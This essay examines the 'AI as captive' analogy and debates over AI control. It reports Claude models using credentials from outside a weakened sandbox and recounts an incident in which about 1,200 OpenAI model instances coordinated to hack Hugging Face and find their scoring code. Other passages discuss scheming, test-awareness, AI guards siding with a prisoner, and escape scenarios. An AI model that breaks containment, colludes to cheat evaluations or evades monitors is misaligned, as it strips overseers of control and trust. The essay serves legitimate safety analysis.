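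Anthropic tested how often its models cross a boundary when they can by placing them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and recording whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, as Pogorelec reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The newer model was no less capable of finding weaknesses. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. So a model can become better at breaking out without trying to more often. Because the sandbox was deliberately weak, these rates are evidence about the models' inclinations, not about how well a strong box would hold.

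Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. If it suspected a test in half of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate in the other half would be 6.2%, still far below 39%. Suspicion could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios and Mythos 5 never did. A model may also suspect a test without saying so, or say so and behave as it would have anyway, so counting stated suspicions cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

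## Objections to casting humans as the children

Critics of the analogy point to several differences between AI developers and children. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain or delete a model that leaves its box, a power that the children in Tegmark's analogy do not have over the adult. Some differences affect whether the captive would want to escape, while others affect whether it could or how wide the capability gap would be.

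### The captors made the captive

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, uses an analogy in which the child chooses the adult. An eight-year-old has inherited a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to ask for advice. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make. The child has to design an interview or work trial to choose among the applicants, without résumés or references. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who please the child now in ways that hurt the child later, or schemers, who want the money and power for themselves.

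Hiring resembles AI training more than imprisonment does, because training favors some possible AIs over others based on their performance. But a child who is hiring still has much less power than a developer. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose note that parents rely on rewards, punishments and good examples because they cannot edit the connections in a child's brain, whereas developers can edit a model directly. Developers use gradient descent, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers affects its score and adjusts them all to raise that score. Pope and Belrose argue that if a model were secretly plotting murder, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it to raise the score. Developers can also wipe a model's memory and repeat an experiment exactly.

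One objection is that developers, unlike the children, can shape their captive's aims before it becomes dangerous. This objection is mainly about the captive's motives, but it also applies to its abilities, because developers can interrupt it or restore an earlier version.

Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that much of this sounded plausible for AIs trained like the language models of the time, but would not apply to the brain-like agents he expects. A person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's constant learning overwriting it. An agent that learns as it works also no longer exactly matches the agent its developers tested. Belrose commented that developers could include this learning in their tests. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, pointed out that a year's close study of a person would not become worthless once the person read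 the morning newspaper. Byrnes agreed, but thought a better comparison was how someone's values might change over years of unfamiliar work.

Developers can also change much more of a model than they understand. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* describes "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Belrose is right that developers can use gradient descent to change the weights directly without anybody understanding them, but gradient descent reinforces whatever the developers score highly. If they give high marks to lies they fail to notice, it will strengthen the circuitry that produces those lies. Sam Marks, who agrees that developers have real advantages over parents, raised this worry in his comment on the exchange.

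Holden Karnofsky, who has written extensively about AI risk, suggested that the eight-year-old in Cotra's analogy might be able to read minds. Similarly, researchers would decode enough of a model's internal workings to tell whether it believed what it said and whether it had unintended aims. He gave them about even odds of succeeding if they had less than a decade before AI transformed the world.

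Even partial mind-reading would help. In the earlier example, the children's suspicion of a captive with a clean record never fell below about 18%, because he might be a faker who never slips. Suppose they had a mind scan that flagged 80% of fakers and 5% of honest captives. A clean scan would lower their suspicion from 18% to about 4%. But Karnofsky warns that developers who discard or retrain every model that looks unsafe inside may end up selecting models that only look safe. If this selection reduced the share of fakers the scan caught to 20%, a clean result would lower the children's suspicion only to about 16%.

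Repeated experiments also have a limit. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, argues that developers who don't understand how a sufficiently smart AI thinks could not convince it that a simulated world was real.

### How fast the gap opens

In Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Prometheus overtakes its makers within a day. Robin Hanson argues in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, that this would require a simple, general design for intelligence that one small team could find and keep secret. The design would have to make a machine better at thinking in general, so that it then needed only modest data and hardware to learn any particular skill. People do not learn that way. Students mostly pick up specific skills, and often cannot apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. The nearest precedent Hanson can find is the human ability to talk,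 reason and copy one another, and even with that ability people took roughly a million years to take over. Tegmark argues that a team that improved fast enough could stay ahead of its rivals. Hanson replies that this is little evidence that any team will improve that fast.

Developments in AI since 2017 partly support each of them. Training on huge quantities of text produced models with a very wide range of skills, so generality came more easily than Hanson's comparison with students suggests. But the training took enormous amounts of data and hardware, and several companies reached similar levels at around the same time.

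If the captive's abilities grew more slowly, the captors would have more time while they could still overpower the captive. If they needed six months to understand and correct a serious fault, a gap in ability that opened in a day would leave no time for corrections, while one that opened over five years would leave time for about ten. The captive's motive could be the same in both cases.

Nicholas Decker goes further and expects this kind of correction to be enough, as he thinks it has been in aviation. When metal fatigue in an engine causes an accident, regulators require inspections. Engineers also test in advance and build in redundancy rather than waiting to learn from a crash. Decker says that if somebody invented flying saucers, engineers would make them safe by the same methods, and he thinks the same will be true of AI.

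Scott Alexander's parable of Decker among the demons is a reply to this comparison. The demons' plan would leave about ten thousand of them with ten million strong human slaves. When Decker asks how they will keep control, a duke tells him that armchair theorizing is useless and that the demons will learn to control strong slaves by working with them, as they did with weak ones. Decker himself holds this view. An old scholar proposes instead that slave traders be made to insure against damage, so that those who trained their slaves badly would pay more.

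Alexander's story does not depend on a sudden leap in intelligence, since Decker is no cleverer at the end than at the beginning. The danger is that numbers and strength will leave the demons unable to punish him. Reaching that point slowly would not by itself give him a reason to stay loyal afterwards, though it might give the demons more warning. They plan to test their methods on an army that already outnumbers them, whereas a cautious engineer would start with ten copies and see whether any of them misbehaved.

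Decker could also say that an AI, like an aircraft, has random faults and no wish for freedom. Alexander answers with the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. About 1,200 instances of OpenAI's models, each supposed to work alone on a hacking test, found a way to share a message board, accepted a leader and divided up the work of cheating. They attacked Hugging Face to look for the code that scored them, which is unlike any fault in an aircraft. But Alexander also notes that the models took few steps to hide from people and never discussed copying themselves to computers outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI could still discover what had gone wrong and start correcting it, which is how Decker expects safety to improve.

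### Guards as capable as the prisoner

Developers will be able to get help from other AIs, whereas Tegmark's five-year-olds have no other adults to call on. Karnofsky suggests that Cotra's child could ask the job candidates to criticize one another, so that the child would only have to check some basic facts. This kind of help would make it harder for the captive to escape, because it would narrow the gap in ability between the captive and its captors as a group.

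Byrnes was at first skeptical of this idea. He wrote that AI assistants would miss some misconduct and would probably be scheming themselves. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that Byrnes was assuming the hostile AI had perfect abilities while the helpful ones were bound to be flawed. "Pick an assumption and stick with it!" he wrote. Shah argued that the assistants need only be good enough that the AI in training cannot systematically exploit them. To get assistants that aren't scheming, he proposed starting with a human who isn't, then using each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next AI.

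Guards do not have to be perfect, as the earlier example of the food-stealing captive shows. If they caught only 30% of thefts, the captive would still lose an average of half a point per theft, provided it could not predict which thefts they would miss.

Byrnes conceded that Shah had a valid counterargument, and he rewrote the passage. He now grants that assistants might keep a comparably powerful AI from going too far wrong in training, but says his claim was only about what the AI would want. He compares the AI to a small child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and sincerely says he would like to climb the biggest mountain in the world. It is easy to stop him from climbing Everest but hard to stop him from wanting to, because somebody would have to follow him around and keep him off every hill and tree. Climbing the play structure corresponds to the AI breaking a minor rule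 without getting caught, and climbing Everest corresponds to it sending a copy of itself into the world to seize power.

Byrnes's reply leaves open whether the captive would ever get a chance to escape. That concession matters because a captive who wants to leave but cannot is still confined. But children grow up, and some who dreamed of climbing Everest later do. An AI could likewise become more capable, so its guards would have to keep improving for as long as it did.

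Pope and Belrose write that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that the process might continue indefinitely. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's reply to them, accepts this if each generation can make sure that the next is truly aligned with it. He doubts it would work if monitoring only stops each generation from doing harm, since an unwilling AI might turn on its overseers once its work became too hard for people to check. Small risks also add up over generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing good aims to the next, ten handovers in a row would all succeed about 60% of the time. With a 99% chance, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time.

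AI guards might also side with the prisoner. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 90% of the instances on the message board at the time joined the attack. But they all had similar tasks to cheat on, and nobody had asked any of them to watch the others, so their cooperation is weak evidence about how AI guards would behave.

### A captive without human drives

The adult in Tegmark's cell has human desires. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire for self-preservation or dominance. People have those drives because evolution favored them, and developers need not build them into a machine. If he is right, readers who imagine themselves in the cell are attributing to the AI a motive it may not have.

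The usual reply is that escape is an instrumental goal, useful even to an AI that places no value on freedom or survival. Byrnes says this applies only if the AI strongly wants something to happen in the world, wants it more than it wants to obey, and is capable enough to act on it. LeCun's point therefore holds for an AI that answers questions and doesn't care what happens next. It also holds for one that cares enough about consent, like the adult who stays in the cell because the children have not agreed to let him out.

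Byrnes expects somebody to build the dangerous kind of AI anyway. People who badly want better solar cells, or victory in a war, may decide that the best way to get them is to build an AI that wants the same thing. Others may feel it is unethical to make only subservient AIs with no aspirations of their own, and a few will build one with its own aspirations just to see what happens. His prediction depends on what many developers choose to do, whereas Tegmark's scene concerns a single captive.

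The adult also has a future outside the cell to plan for, but Shah doubts that training would make an AI plan that far ahead. Developers reward an AI for what it does over a limited period, currently a short one, so it should seek power only if doing so increases its reward within that period. Byrnes answers that people plan much further ahead than anything they have experienced, and that his ten-year-old has a career plan for the next 30 years. But the boy has human drives and has grown up around adults with careers, so his plan doesn't show that rewards for short tasks would produce such long-term ambition in an AI. Another commenter gives a more direct reason to expect AIs to plan further ahead. Many of the most valuable tasks depend on long memory, so companies may come to reward AIs for work that lasts a year or even ten.

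An AI that lacks the human drives behind resentment might also lack those behind kindness. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes lists intuitions that come easily to people, including that kindness is natural and that callously exploiting others is a strange exception. He guesses that the innate drives behind human kindness would fill hundreds of lines of code that nobody yet knows how to write. Tegmark's adult wants the children to flourish. A captive with no human drives would not resent the cell, but it also would not mind harming the children unless its developers had managed to make it care about them.

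### Options the captors cannot imagine

Some writers think the analogy understates the gap between humans and a superintelligence, because five-year-olds belong to the same species as adults and will catch up with them in 15 years.

Lawrence Kesteloot, in *AGI Analogies* (2018), imagines two cats who agree to sit still whatever happens. A person with a laser pointer can easily make them break the agreement. A cat might tempt or persuade another cat to move, but it would never think of inventing a laser, and the cats would not recognize the moving dot as an attack. Kesteloot says people make a similar mistake to the cats when they picture an AI talking its way out of a box, because they imagine a very clever human with better arguments. If he is right, Yudkowsky's game could not test the most dangerous methods, since a human played the AI.

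His other example is less convincing. Cows have induced people to feed and house them by being good to eat, a strategy no human in need of protection would think of trying. But the cows did not plan this, and it keeps them captive until they are slaughtered. The laser pointer works because cats have a reflex to chase moving things, and people may or may not have a weakness that an AI could exploit as easily. Kesteloot's point concerns the captive's ability, and like Tegmark's remark that nobody can imagine the best escape plans, it does not help compare one box with another.

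The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a very wide gap between captive and captors would cause trouble even if the captive never tried to escape. He imagines humans serving ants the way people hope a superintelligence will serve us, and writes short memoirs in the voices of these humans. He assumes that developers can achieve whatever kind of obedience each memoir describes.

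In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the colonies. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways the ants can recognize. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Tegmark's children also lose help when they forbid whatever they do not understand. But the adult can teach the children to read, while humans could never teach an ant what a fungus is.

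Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. When they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the nests and then kill them. The ants would hate the farms if they could understand them. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they knew what humans know, and decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be much like ants.

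Conitzer admits that ants did not create humans and that he may have missed a kind of alignment that would work. He also considers the possibility that AI will not surpass people by so much. It might understand every subject at a level that a very talented person could almost reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still weigh in on its decisions, with effort and some help. He finds this scenario hard to believe, partly because quantum physics is still so unintuitive a century after it was developed. But physicists use it to make accurate predictions, so people can test some ideas that they cannot picture.

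Conitzer thinks a more realistic danger is an AI that greatly surpasses people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, but remains worse than them in others. Neither the children analogy nor the ant analogy has a captive like that, because the captors have no important skill that the captive lacks.
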